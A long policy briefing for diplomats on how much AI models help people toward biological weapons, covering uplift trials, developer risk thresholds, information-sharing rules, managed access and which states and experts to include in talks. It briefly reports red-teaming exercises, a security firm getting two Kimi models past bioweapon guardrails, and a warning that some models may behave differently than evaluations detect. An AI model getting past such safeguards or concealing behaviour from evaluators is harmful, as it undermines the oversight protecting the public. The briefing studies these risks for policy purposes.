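The AI group did better on other measures. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences in the four tasks after the basic skills test was statistically significant in the full sample. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also broke the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. AI seems to have helped people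 start and get further, even when they did not finish.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical such task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A beginner with a 10% chance of succeeding without AI would have about a 14% chance with it, with an interval from about 7% to 26%. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome, but it uses much more of the data.

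Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

### Why the trial does not settle the question for newer models

The trial was too small for the success rates the researchers observed. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but the tasks proved much harder. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. "No significant difference" here means that the researchers could not tell whether AI made a difference, and a delegate's one-line summary can easily omit this.

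The models have also changed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, from the research groups SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI for one of the harder tasks, which involves planning on a computer before the physical work begins. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned this part correctly and that most of them then failed in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and that the flawed plans often resulted from wrong advice from the models. Of those 29 people, 12 (about 41%) succeeded. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, and the team expects that a trial with 2026 models could find more uplift.

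This reanalysis weakens one popular reading of the trial, that beginners failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work, but it does not prove the opposite. The people who planned correctly may have been more able, so we can't infer from their success rate how the others would have done with better advice. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also from SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally that governments should not treat inexperience as a dependable defence. The biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos sees the more immediate danger in scientists who already work with pathogens. She says in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, that AI amplifies their expertise and does not remove the need for it. The trial can't test her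 claim because its participants were beginners.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A determined person might practise with AI for longer than four hours before starting, or use specialised software that the participants did not have. But a real attempt would also be harder in some ways, because it would involve obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project, none of which the participants had to do. No trial of comparable size with 2026 models appears to be public.

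The measured effect is much larger on computer tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave beginners difficult biology problems from eight task sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners were not using the models as effectively as they could have.

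This study also has weaknesses. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written tasks, 47 people with programming experience did the coding tasks, and everyone knew whether they had AI. Still, the gap between a fourfold gain on paper and perhaps a 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory is roughly what one would expect if AI improves planning much faster than practical work. The safest conclusion for diplomats is that mid-2025 models helped beginners a lot with knowledge and at most modestly in the laboratory, and that the laboratory finding could already be out of date.

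Such delays are normal in this field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. One participant pointed out that research influencing policy that year had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

### What developers report about their own models

AI companies can test a model before release, but they can't wait for an eight-week trial each time. Several have instead set capability thresholds in advance. When a company decides that a model has reached one, or can't rule this out, it adds stronger safeguards.

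OpenAI first applied its "High" rating for biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. The rating is for models that could give meaningful help to a person with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and applied the rating as a precaution. It did the same for GPT-5 a month later. The rating therefore reflects how OpenAI chose to act under uncertainty. Delegates would misread it if they cited it as proof that chatbots can teach people to make weapons, or dismissed it because that proof is missing.

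Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons risk. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and the company treats its leading models as having reached it. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons, which could have far more serious consequences. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of one model with different safeguards. In its *System Card* (2026) for them, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached CB-2.

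Anthropic came to the same view of Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results of a red-teaming exercise. Teams of specialists had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken the teams 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

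Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic never states what score would have changed it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the thresholds in an agreement, because readers can see scores rise from one model to the next without knowing how far they are from the threshold. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so "not reached" in June and "not reached" in November may not mean quite the same thing. OpenAI's High threshold resembles Anthropic's CB-1, but each company wrote its own definition and tests for it differently.

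### What AI-designed viruses show

Meyer told delegates in Geneva about viruses unknown in nature. The main public evidence is the Arc Institute and Stanford experiment, whose viruses infect only bacteria, though some delegates may have imagined a new human disease. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that 16 of the AI-generated designs worked. Doctors hope to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Deanna Lee, host of RAND's podcast episode *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), calls the result a warning sign.

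The experiment was the first to show that a biological AI model can propose a complete, working genome. It did not measure uplift, because experienced scientists did the work in a well-equipped laboratory and no second team attempted it without AI. There is even less evidence on AI agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

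### Why delegations read the same evidence differently

Test results for Chinese models can quickly become a matter of political dispute. In 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%, and presented this as a possible danger. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of the report. In their introduction, the editors do not dispute the score, but they tell readers that the text is coloured by American conjecture and does not represent objective fact, and that claims of this kind serve to lobby for measures against China.

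Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the security company Mindgard got two Kimi models to discuss biological weapons but did not establish whether the information would have worked. Their developer, Moonshot AI, said it was reviewing the findings. This test and the earlier evaluation, in which a Kimi model refused less reliably than American ones, are evidence about safeguards, but they do not show how much the models could help anyone.

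Governments can also choose the test that suits them. Refusals matter a great deal for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because every user faces the same safeguards. They matter less for an open-weight model, because the developer no longer controls its safeguards. Hall (2026) discusses this limit in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Comparing refusals will tend to favour American companies, but comparing what models can do without safeguards will make those companies look worse, since they build the most capable models.

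Officials acting in good faith could still disagree about the Hong trial. A cautious health ministry might plan for the top of the interval, 2.62, because being wrong could do so much harm. A science ministry that wants its universities to have the best tools might point out that the interval is also consistent with no effect. A country worried mainly about military laboratories might set the trial aside because it tested beginners. A suspicious delegation might add that the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design. All of these officials have read the figures correctly, and another trial would satisfy only some of them.

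### What the evaluation working group is meant to settle

NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, have set up a working group to address part of this problem. Its members come from organisations that test the biological capabilities of AI in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and SecureBio provides technical advice. Evaluators in these places have developed their methods with little contact. NTI warns that readers may therefore attribute differences in test results to the models when they come from the testing methods.

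One example is the setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. A model set to "high" may score lower than the same model set to "max", and evaluators do not always report which they used. Two teams could then publish different scores for the same model, and each government could believe its own team. The working group plans a common reporting template covering the model and its settings, the test procedure, the results, the assumptions, the limitations and the decision the test should inform. It will also set out when two results are comparable.

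The most useful part for diplomats may be a planned exercise in which all the participants receive the same finding and say what they would do about it. NTI wants to identify why their answers differ. Participants may interpret the evidence differently, assume different attackers and uses of the model, or have different rules about how much risk justifies action. More testing could resolve disagreements about the evidence, but how much risk justifies action is a policy question, and officials would save time by recognising that.

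The group has deliberately narrow powers. It will not test or certify models, and it has no say in whether a company releases one. Its reporting rules will be voluntary. It does not publish its membership, and participants may repeat what they hear but not say who said it. This confidentiality makes it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to speak frankly, but it also means that governments have to take the group's conclusions partly on trust. The group cannot settle how much uplift AI provides, but at best it will make the next set of results harder to misread.

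### Sorting what delegations can share

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Delegations can discuss most of the evidence they need, such as a trial's size, design and success rates, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The description of the Hong trial above, for example, contains no laboratory instructions. The material behind the summary, such as the model's best answers, is harder to share safely. It helps to agree before a meeting on which categories of information can be shared, so that a scientist doesn't have to decide while speaking.

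| Material | Examples | Suitable audience | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and test methods | Study designs, reporting templates, rules for approving users | All delegations, and usually the public | Too much detail about a safeguard could help someone defeat it |
| Summary results | Group sizes, success rates, intervals, thresholds reached | All delegations, and usually the public | Readers may turn an uncertain score into a ranking of countries |
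| Dangerous detail | Harmful answers, exact prompts, technical weaknesses, experimental instructions | A few approved specialists with a need to see it, or nobody | It could help an attacker, and nobody can take it back |

The NTI and Concordia AI group has a strict version of these rules. Participants may discuss only lawfully published information, and only at a general level. They may not share exact prompts, biological protocols, weaknesses of particular models or methods of getting past safeguards. They also may not share secret material, even with names removed. These limits keep the meetings safe and help participants avoid breaking export laws or company rules, but they prevent participants from examining the strongest evidence together.

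Researchers face the same choice when they publish. Hong and colleagues' advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publication before authorising it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting favoured publishing findings for accountability and sharing sensitive details with selected people through protected channels. Governments could copy this arrangement in their talks, provided they disclose how much the public version leaves out. Otherwise, a summary that omitted the most worrying result would mislead the delegations that have only the summary.

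### Managed access in practice

Managed access is a middle course between publication and secrecy, in which the owner of sensitive material shows it only to people who can prove who they are and why they need it. Microsoft researchers used this approach for a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They had found a weakness in the software that DNA suppliers use for synthesis screening, and they warned suppliers privately and worked with them on a repair before publishing. The article explains the problem and the repair in general terms, while the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code.

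A scientist who wants to see that material applies with a name, an institution and a purpose. Experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. It is divided into tiers by sensitivity, so a person who needs only the less sensitive part doesn't get the rest, and there is a procedure for releasing it once it no longer poses a danger. An international body controls access, which is easier for a foreign scientist to accept than applying to a rival government. The weak point, as with Guerra's tiered access, is deciding who counts as a legitimate scientist.

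Companies use a similar approach for AI models. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, which is broadly available, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a less capable model. Organisations can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, and said that the protection was as strong. If this is right, better filters can obstruct ordinary scientists less, but an outsider would need to test both claims.

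Biological data raise the same problem at an earlier stage, because biological AI models get their capabilities from their training data. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data for its Evo models. Such exclusions achieve little if other developers can train on the missing data, so some researchers want a common system for grading data, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The great majority of data would stay open, but researchers would need approval and a secure computer to use a small class of data, such as new results that could help a model predict what makes a pathogen more dangerous.

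Grading works best for unpublished data, since copies of existing databases are already held around the world. It can also conflict with public health. During an outbreak, scientists need to share the genome of a new virus within days, and delaying it for review could lead to deaths. Any grading scheme that governments discuss should therefore exempt outbreak data or review it very quickly.

### Secrets that nobody outside can check

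Companies and governments have other reasons for secrecy. A company may want to protect its trade secrets, avoid helping attackers or avoid embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell these motives apart. Anthropic's August report has a section on redaction, the removal of text before publication, so readers at least know that they do not have the whole document. As Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also admitted in the August report that it had let contractors have 133 million exchanges with its models over 11 months without the classifiers that guard against biological weapons work. It also downgraded a verdict that it had published in February. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the gap, but for most of a year governments could have relied on a safeguard that was partly missing, and they learned of this only because the company told them.

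State classification goes further. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint congressional report on Chinese AI models, which warns that their behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. The report has a classified annex. There may be good reasons for this, such as protecting an intelligence source, but Chinese officials can answer only the public part. China's government also keeps its assessments secret. If each side says its best evidence is classified, negotiators will have very little evidence to discuss.

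The objection to all these arrangements is that secrecy prevents independent checking. A company allowed to withhold dangerous details can also withhold a failed test, and outside scientists can't repeat an experiment without knowing its method. Biology has a long history of published claims that other laboratories could not reproduce, so results that outsiders can't check may be wrong.

One answer is to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute and METR, an American research organisation, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called at the end of November for legally required independent tests and for evaluators who work within the companies and have access similar to that of employees. Britain is also setting up an AI Biosecurity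 Lab, which Hindustan Times reports will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will have unusual access and resources, but as much as two-thirds of its money could come from companies whose models it may have to criticise.

These evaluators can reassure their own governments more easily than foreign ones. A Chinese delegation has little reason to accept a British institute's verdict on an American model when it can't see the tests, and American officials would have similar doubts about a Chinese institute's verdict. Open-weight models are the easiest for other countries to check, because American, British or Indian scientists can download a Chinese one and test it themselves, but they are also the hardest to control after release. The developers of the most capable American models still choose who can test them fully.

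## Choosing the states and experts

The choice of participants affects whether an agreement would work. It also affects how many governments will believe the evidence, because countries that cannot test the leading AI models themselves have to rely on the countries and companies that can. Organisers can choose better by asking what each state controls that an agreement would need, and what it would lose in a severe epidemic, than by starting with allies or the members of an existing group, as they tend to do.

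### What gives a state a claim to a seat

States whose companies develop the leading models have the clearest claim to a place in the talks, because their governments can require tests before release or limit who gets access. Only the US government could have ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, as it did in June 2026. The company withdrew one of them from public use until the government relented (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

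The talks need to include states whose companies publish open-weight models, because nobody can recall such a model after release. Almost all Chinese models are open, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to publish open models too. Goldsmith, who studies AI and corporate governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that governments largely neglect the danger that open models could speed up work on biological weapons, and that the US and China both have an interest in managing it.

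States that host DNA synthesis companies can regulate the step at which a design becomes physical material. Large suppliers operate in the United States, China and Europe, so a screening agreement that omitted any of the three would leave much of the market without common rules.

States with large high-security laboratories or past weapons programmes hold dangerous material and employ people who know how to handle it. The United States and Russia, for example, hold the only two authorised stocks of smallpox virus. Such states have the most to explain and to hide, and other governments suspect them most.

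States with weak health systems have a claim to a place in the talks mainly because of what they would suffer. The West African Ebola epidemic began in December 2013, but health authorities did not identify the disease until March 2014, and it killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. These states also control early warnings that richer countries need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because it expected foreign companies to make them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries responded with travel bans, which gives governments that expect the same treatment a reason to delay their reports.

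### Seven candidates

The table applies these criteria to six obvious candidates and to a group of states from Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. The entries are judgements, and the last column gives what an agreement would lack if the participant stayed away.

| Participant | What it controls | Why it might hesitate | What an agreement would lack without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The most capable models, large synthesis companies and biodefence laboratories | Fear of slowing its own companies | Early tests of the strongest models |
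| China | Many of the leading open-weight models, large synthesis companies | Suspicion that safety rules are a way to hold it back | Any influence over how those models reach the public |
| United Kingdom | An experienced public testing institute | Dependence on American companies for access | Evaluators who do not work for a developer |
| European Union | A large market with binding AI law, synthesis companies | 27 governments have to agree | Rules that foreign companies already have to follow |
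| Russia | Large state laboratories, knowledge of the Soviet programme | Hostility towards the West since the invasion of Ukraine | A good chance of consensus in Geneva |
| India | A very large vaccine industry and many AI users | Dislike of controls on access to technology | A large state outside the US–China rivalry |
| Regional group | Outbreak reports, many votes in universal bodies | Small delegations, doubt that they would benefit | Early warning and broad acceptance |

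Whether to include Russia is the hardest choice. It does not lead in AI, and many Western governments avoid meeting its officials, so a group could work faster without it. But Russia can block any text that later comes before the BWC under the consensus rule, and its diplomats would be more likely to do so if they hadn't seen the text until it was finished. Giving Russian scientists an unofficial seat would have few drawbacks and would help the group learn early which passages Moscow is likely to reject.

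India has a stronger claim to a place in the talks than its AI companies alone would give it, because much of the world would depend on Indian factories for vaccines if a new disease spread. Indian officials are also likely to cite Article X against restrictions, and it is better to hear that objection while the text can still change.

The regional group should have one seat for each of its three regions, because a single delegate could not speak for all of them. The regions should also choose their own representatives. If Washington or Beijing picked them, the seats would go to friendly governments and those governments would have little influence with neighbouring states. Brazil is a plausible choice for Latin America, since its ambassador already chairs the BWC negotiations.

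This list still leaves out states with good claims to a place. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, reports that the United Arab Emirates has published a framework for the risks of the most advanced AI and that South Korea has passed a law. Japan and Singapore have strong laboratories. Any group small enough to work quickly will offend someone, but organisers can reduce the offence by publishing the selection criteria before sending invitations.

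### Two states, a small group or everyone

The case for starting with two states, the United States and China, is that they have most of the leading models. R. David Edelman of MIT, a member of the Brookings Institution's unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University, makes this case in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He thinks that international organisations may find it even harder than national governments to keep up with AI, and that talks between the two countries will therefore stay at the front of the global discussion. Two governments also have fewer texts to approve and fewer secrets to protect from third parties.

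Other countries may resent rules that the United States and China wrote for them, and some Chinese scholars reject the idea of the two countries governing AI as a pair. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) that cooperation is not meant to create a "G2", although no framework could work without both countries. A two-state format is also fragile. The official AI dialogue met once under President Biden, in May 2024, and it was two years before the two countries agreed to resume it.

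A small group can add what the two states lack, such as European synthesis companies and British evaluators. Third countries may also improve talks between the Americans and Chinese. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) advise organisers to include them even when the main aim is to influence the two powers, because their presence makes it harder to treat every point as a win for one side. A small group also risks becoming an alliance. When governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, they left out China, a choice that MacCarthy and Schonander regret. The network's members can share testing methods, but they cannot settle disagreements with China there.

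A universal forum gives every government a voice and has the best claim to represent the world. But it is slow and can exclude the people who build the technology. Edelman points out that "intergovernmental" in UN usage generally means that companies and civil society groups are not invited. Excluding them worked better for nuclear weapons, which states developed, than it would for AI, which is largely a private invention. He has heard delegates in Geneva propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He grants that the idea is clear and powerful, but doubts that one body could handle all the concerns about AI.

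| Format | Speed | Reach | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Fast while both leaders want it; stops when relations sour | Most leading models and many synthesis companies | Weak outside the two countries |
| Small group of about nine seats | Perhaps one to three years | Adds European companies, public evaluators, vaccine makers and early warning | Moderate, if regions choose their own members |
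| Universal forum | Many years | Every country in principle, often without companies | Strong |

The small group is probably the best place to negotiate technical rules, such as a common standard for screening DNA orders, because it would include the states that have to enforce them and could still finish a draft. Warnings about an incident are better handled between two states, because a warning that has to go through nine capitals will arrive late. Anything that claims to interpret the BWC has to go to all states parties, however long that takes.

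### Which experts to invite

The delegations at the official meeting of May 2024 were poorly matched. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, calls the meeting "shambolic" in a podcast and blames poor preparation, which left the two sides with different expectations of the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander want each country to pair senior officials with people who understand the technology. Talks on biological risks need experts from several professions, because no single profession covers the whole path from an AI model to an outbreak.

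Arms control diplomats know what their governments have already promised and which words would commit them to more. Without them, scientists may write a sensible proposal that no government can sign. For instance, if a text described an AI model as a biological weapon, delegates would argue about the scope of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention and might neglect a useful safety measure.

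Virologists can say which laboratory steps remain difficult, which helps delegates avoid treating an AI model's high test score as proof that it can produce a working weapon. Public health officials know things that virologists may not, such as how a ministry gets vaccine to a remote province or how a new reporting duty would affect a hospital in the first week of an epidemic. If both groups are missing, delegates may adopt data rules that slow the response to a natural disease.

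AI evaluators can explain whether two test results are comparable and whether a test measured a model's ability or only its tendency to refuse. Delegations without evaluators are likely to quote whichever score supports their position.

Company safety staff know what their monitoring can detect and what a developer can still change before release. Governments that write rules without consulting them may demand records that no company keeps, or a test that takes longer than the model stays in use. But they work for the companies under discussion and have reason to prefer rules that their employers already meet. They could give evidence and answer questions, then leave while officials decide.

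The talks should include DNA synthesis providers, which are easy to forget because they are neither AI developers nor government laboratories. The Microsoft researchers who found a weakness in DNA screening software could repair it only because providers worked with them. Providers also know what a check costs and how often it stops a legitimate customer. Without their advice, negotiators may write a rule that burdens careful companies and sends their customers to less careful ones. Makers of desktop synthesis machines, which let laboratories produce their own DNA, should also take part.

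Intelligence analysts may know which groups have shown an interest in biological weapons, and without them the other experts have to plan for imaginary attackers. But foreign scientists may stop speaking freely if analysts attend, and the analysts can't reveal much anyway. It is usually better for each government to have its analysts brief its own delegation beforehand. The analysts also need scientists to challenge their claims. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The claim relied heavily on one informant, who later admitted that he had lied.

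Many foreign ministries could not find or pay for six kinds of specialist. Neighbouring countries could share a virologist and an AI evaluator, and a regional health agency could employ them between meetings.

### What the main unofficial dialogues do

Organisers of unofficial dialogues have already tried several mixes of countries and professions. The dialogue with the broadest mix of countries is run by INHR, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva and the United States, with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Its participants include retired generals, diplomats and people from companies, and come from 13 countries, among them China, India, Russia and the United States. They mainly discuss the safety of military AI, but in May 2024 they formed a separate group on AI and biology, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. During 2025 the group consulted specialists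 in Geneva, at the BWC and a UN-backed AI conference, and in Shanghai.

The group's work led to INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), a list of 20 measures covering both general-purpose models and biological AI models. It recommends that governments make testing for dangerous biological capabilities routine, and study whether to limit open release of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. It warns against making dangerous material in a laboratory to prove that a model poses a danger. It also recommends screening rules for synthesis providers and desktop machines, a national office that other governments can contact about AI and biology, and a way to give BWC states parties scientific advice. Most of these measures begin with national law, so a government could adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

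Fourteen organisations endorsed the list. They include Tianjin University's biosafety centre, Johns Hopkins University's health security centre, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and a development organisation from Guinea. INHR says the recommendations do not necessarily reflect the views of all participants. CNAS experts helped with the drafting, but CNAS does not endorse documents as an institution.

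The AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI runs, concentrates on biology and relies more on specialists. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, the Forum has more than 25 members, including people from Google DeepMind, Twist Bioscience, the Indian Institute of Science and universities in Nigeria, Singapore and Jordan. One working group studies biological design tools, and the other looks ahead at new capabilities, risks and ways to evaluate them. Both pass their drafts to the full Forum for discussion. This method suits technical guidance, and including a DNA supplier and an AI developer helps the Forum notice unworkable advice. The Forum's work includes the 2025 statement on biosecurity risks and regular surveys of new technology. In accompanying recommendations to the statement, NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, the Forum's experts asked funders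 to consider safety and security before paying for a biological AI model, which funders could do sooner than most governments could pass a law.

NTI also holds unofficial talks on biosecurity with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. In a joint statement, the two organisations call for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's laws. They also want experts to develop common standards for overseeing research that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends, and they agree that nobody should ever create mirror life. The statement shows that an American and a Chinese organisation can agree on specific measures. It deals with misuse by non-state actors and does not cover the work of either government's laboratories.

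The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior AI scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started them in Oxford in 2023, and later meetings were held in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants meet for a few days and sign a short consensus statement. The London statement of April 2026, published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), lists cyberattacks as the most urgent danger and biological misuse as the next. It calls for mandatory synthesis screening as an immediate priority. For open-weight models, it recommends that developers remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, while acknowledging that this would only slow the spread. It also proposes giving authorities early access to models with potentially dangerous biological abilities, so that developers do not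 make the important judgements alone.

IDAIS has great authority on AI. But all four founders work in computing, so its statements on biology would be more convincing if virologists and public health officials were among the leading names.

Brookings and Tsinghua University have the longest-running of the four dialogues. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) records that the two sides have met in neutral countries with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They started with national security and AI in general, and took up biology later. Much of their early work was on glossaries. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow quoted by China Daily, says the aim was both to agree on definitions and to learn why the two sides define terms differently.

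Their most relevant text on biology is a set of essays on non-state actors. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, proposes common safety guidelines for American and Chinese models, because malicious users could otherwise pick whichever country's models have weaker rules. He also wants the two countries to share information about people who try to misuse AI, and to set up emergency lines for cases where an attacker makes one country appear responsible for harming the other. Qi Haotian, replying for the Chinese side, supports cooperating in small steps on specific dangers and suggests that unofficial participants begin with joint scenarios. He adds that safety measures must leave poorer countries free to develop, a condition Chan does not discuss at length. Michael O'Hanlon, an American member, agrees with Chan's ideas but doubts they will be enough while the great powers are preparing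 to use the same technologies against each other.

The dialogues are less independent of one another than their separate statements suggest. Five of the organisations that endorsed INHR's recommendations also have people in NTI's Forum: Tianjin University, Concordia AI, Sentinel Bio, the United Services Institution of India and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. When INHR and NTI both recommend synthesis screening, they are partly reporting the opinion of the same experts. The recommendation may still be right, but a government should not count it as two separate findings.

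### Whether any of this has changed policy

Supporters of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue make the strongest claims of influence. MacCarthy and Schonander say it helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting of May 2024. If so, it helped bring the governments together but did not ensure that they prepared well, since their delegations to that meeting were mismatched.

The other claim concerns nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions among the dialogue's contributions. Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in November 2024. The order of events fits the claim, but the United States had already adopted the principle as policy in 2022. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves write that each government accepted it for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only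 the timing and setting of the announcement. The unofficial talks may have shown officials that the other side would agree, but outsiders can't tell how much this mattered without records from both governments.

The public evidence is weaker for biology. It is hard to find a government decision on AI and biology that officials have traced to any of these dialogues. Governments have considered synthesis screening for years, so a new screening law would not by itself show that INHR or IDAIS had persuaded anyone. Better evidence would be an unusual phrase or definition that moved from an unofficial text into an official one, or an official saying where the idea came from.

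An older example is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct written by experts at Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership. In 2021 China and Pakistan presented the guidelines to BWC states parties. This is good evidence that an unofficial document reached the official agenda, though states parties have not made the guidelines binding.

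Some participants also have direct access to official bodies. China set up a national AI safety body, CnAISDA, in 2025. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) names Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng among CnAISDA's leaders. Yao helped found IDAIS, and both men signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. They can carry ideas from unofficial meetings to people who advise the Chinese government, though the government may not act on them. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than American participants. These ties may help their reports reach senior officials, but may also limit what they can say in the meeting.

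Edelman defends unofficial talks on more modest grounds. He says that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a 50-page study, and that outsiders can explore ideas that governments remain free to deny. This is a reasonable case for funding the meetings. But deniability also makes success very hard to prove, because a government that can deny any connection with an idea will seldom give credit for it.

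Unofficial dialogues can do harm too. Guest and colleagues warn that people in participants' own countries may accuse them of helping an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission, which could damage the careers of those most concerned about safety. They suggest discussing concepts instead of technical details and keeping military uses out of the conversation where possible. INHR's biology group had to work around the advice about military uses, because the group grew out of a dialogue on military AI.

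### The AI summits and the United Nations

The AI summits bring governments and companies together. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and later ones took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which named biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of particular concern. In May 2024, ministers in Seoul recognised the risk that a model could help non-state actors make or use biological weapons, but China did not sign their statement. The summits' official names then changed from "safety" to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi, as hosts gave more time to economic benefits. The host government chooses the agenda and the guests, so the attention given to biology can vary widely from one summit to the next.

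Their most lasting product for biology is a series of scientific reports. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts had full control of the content. Fattahi (2026), in a summary with the same title, highlights its finding that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. Xiao Qian, a leading member of the Tsinghua team, cites the report when she argues that Beijing and Washington should discuss AI and biology. Such a report is useful to negotiators because officials from both countries can quote it without appearing to adopt the other side's claims.

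The United Nations has since created two bodies with wider membership. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regional groups, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The panel released a preliminary assessment on 1 July 2026 and plans a full report in 2027. The United Nations (2026) presents the panel's main warning in general terms, saying that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel could make the full report more useful to diplomats by including a separate chapter on biology that describes where its members disagree.

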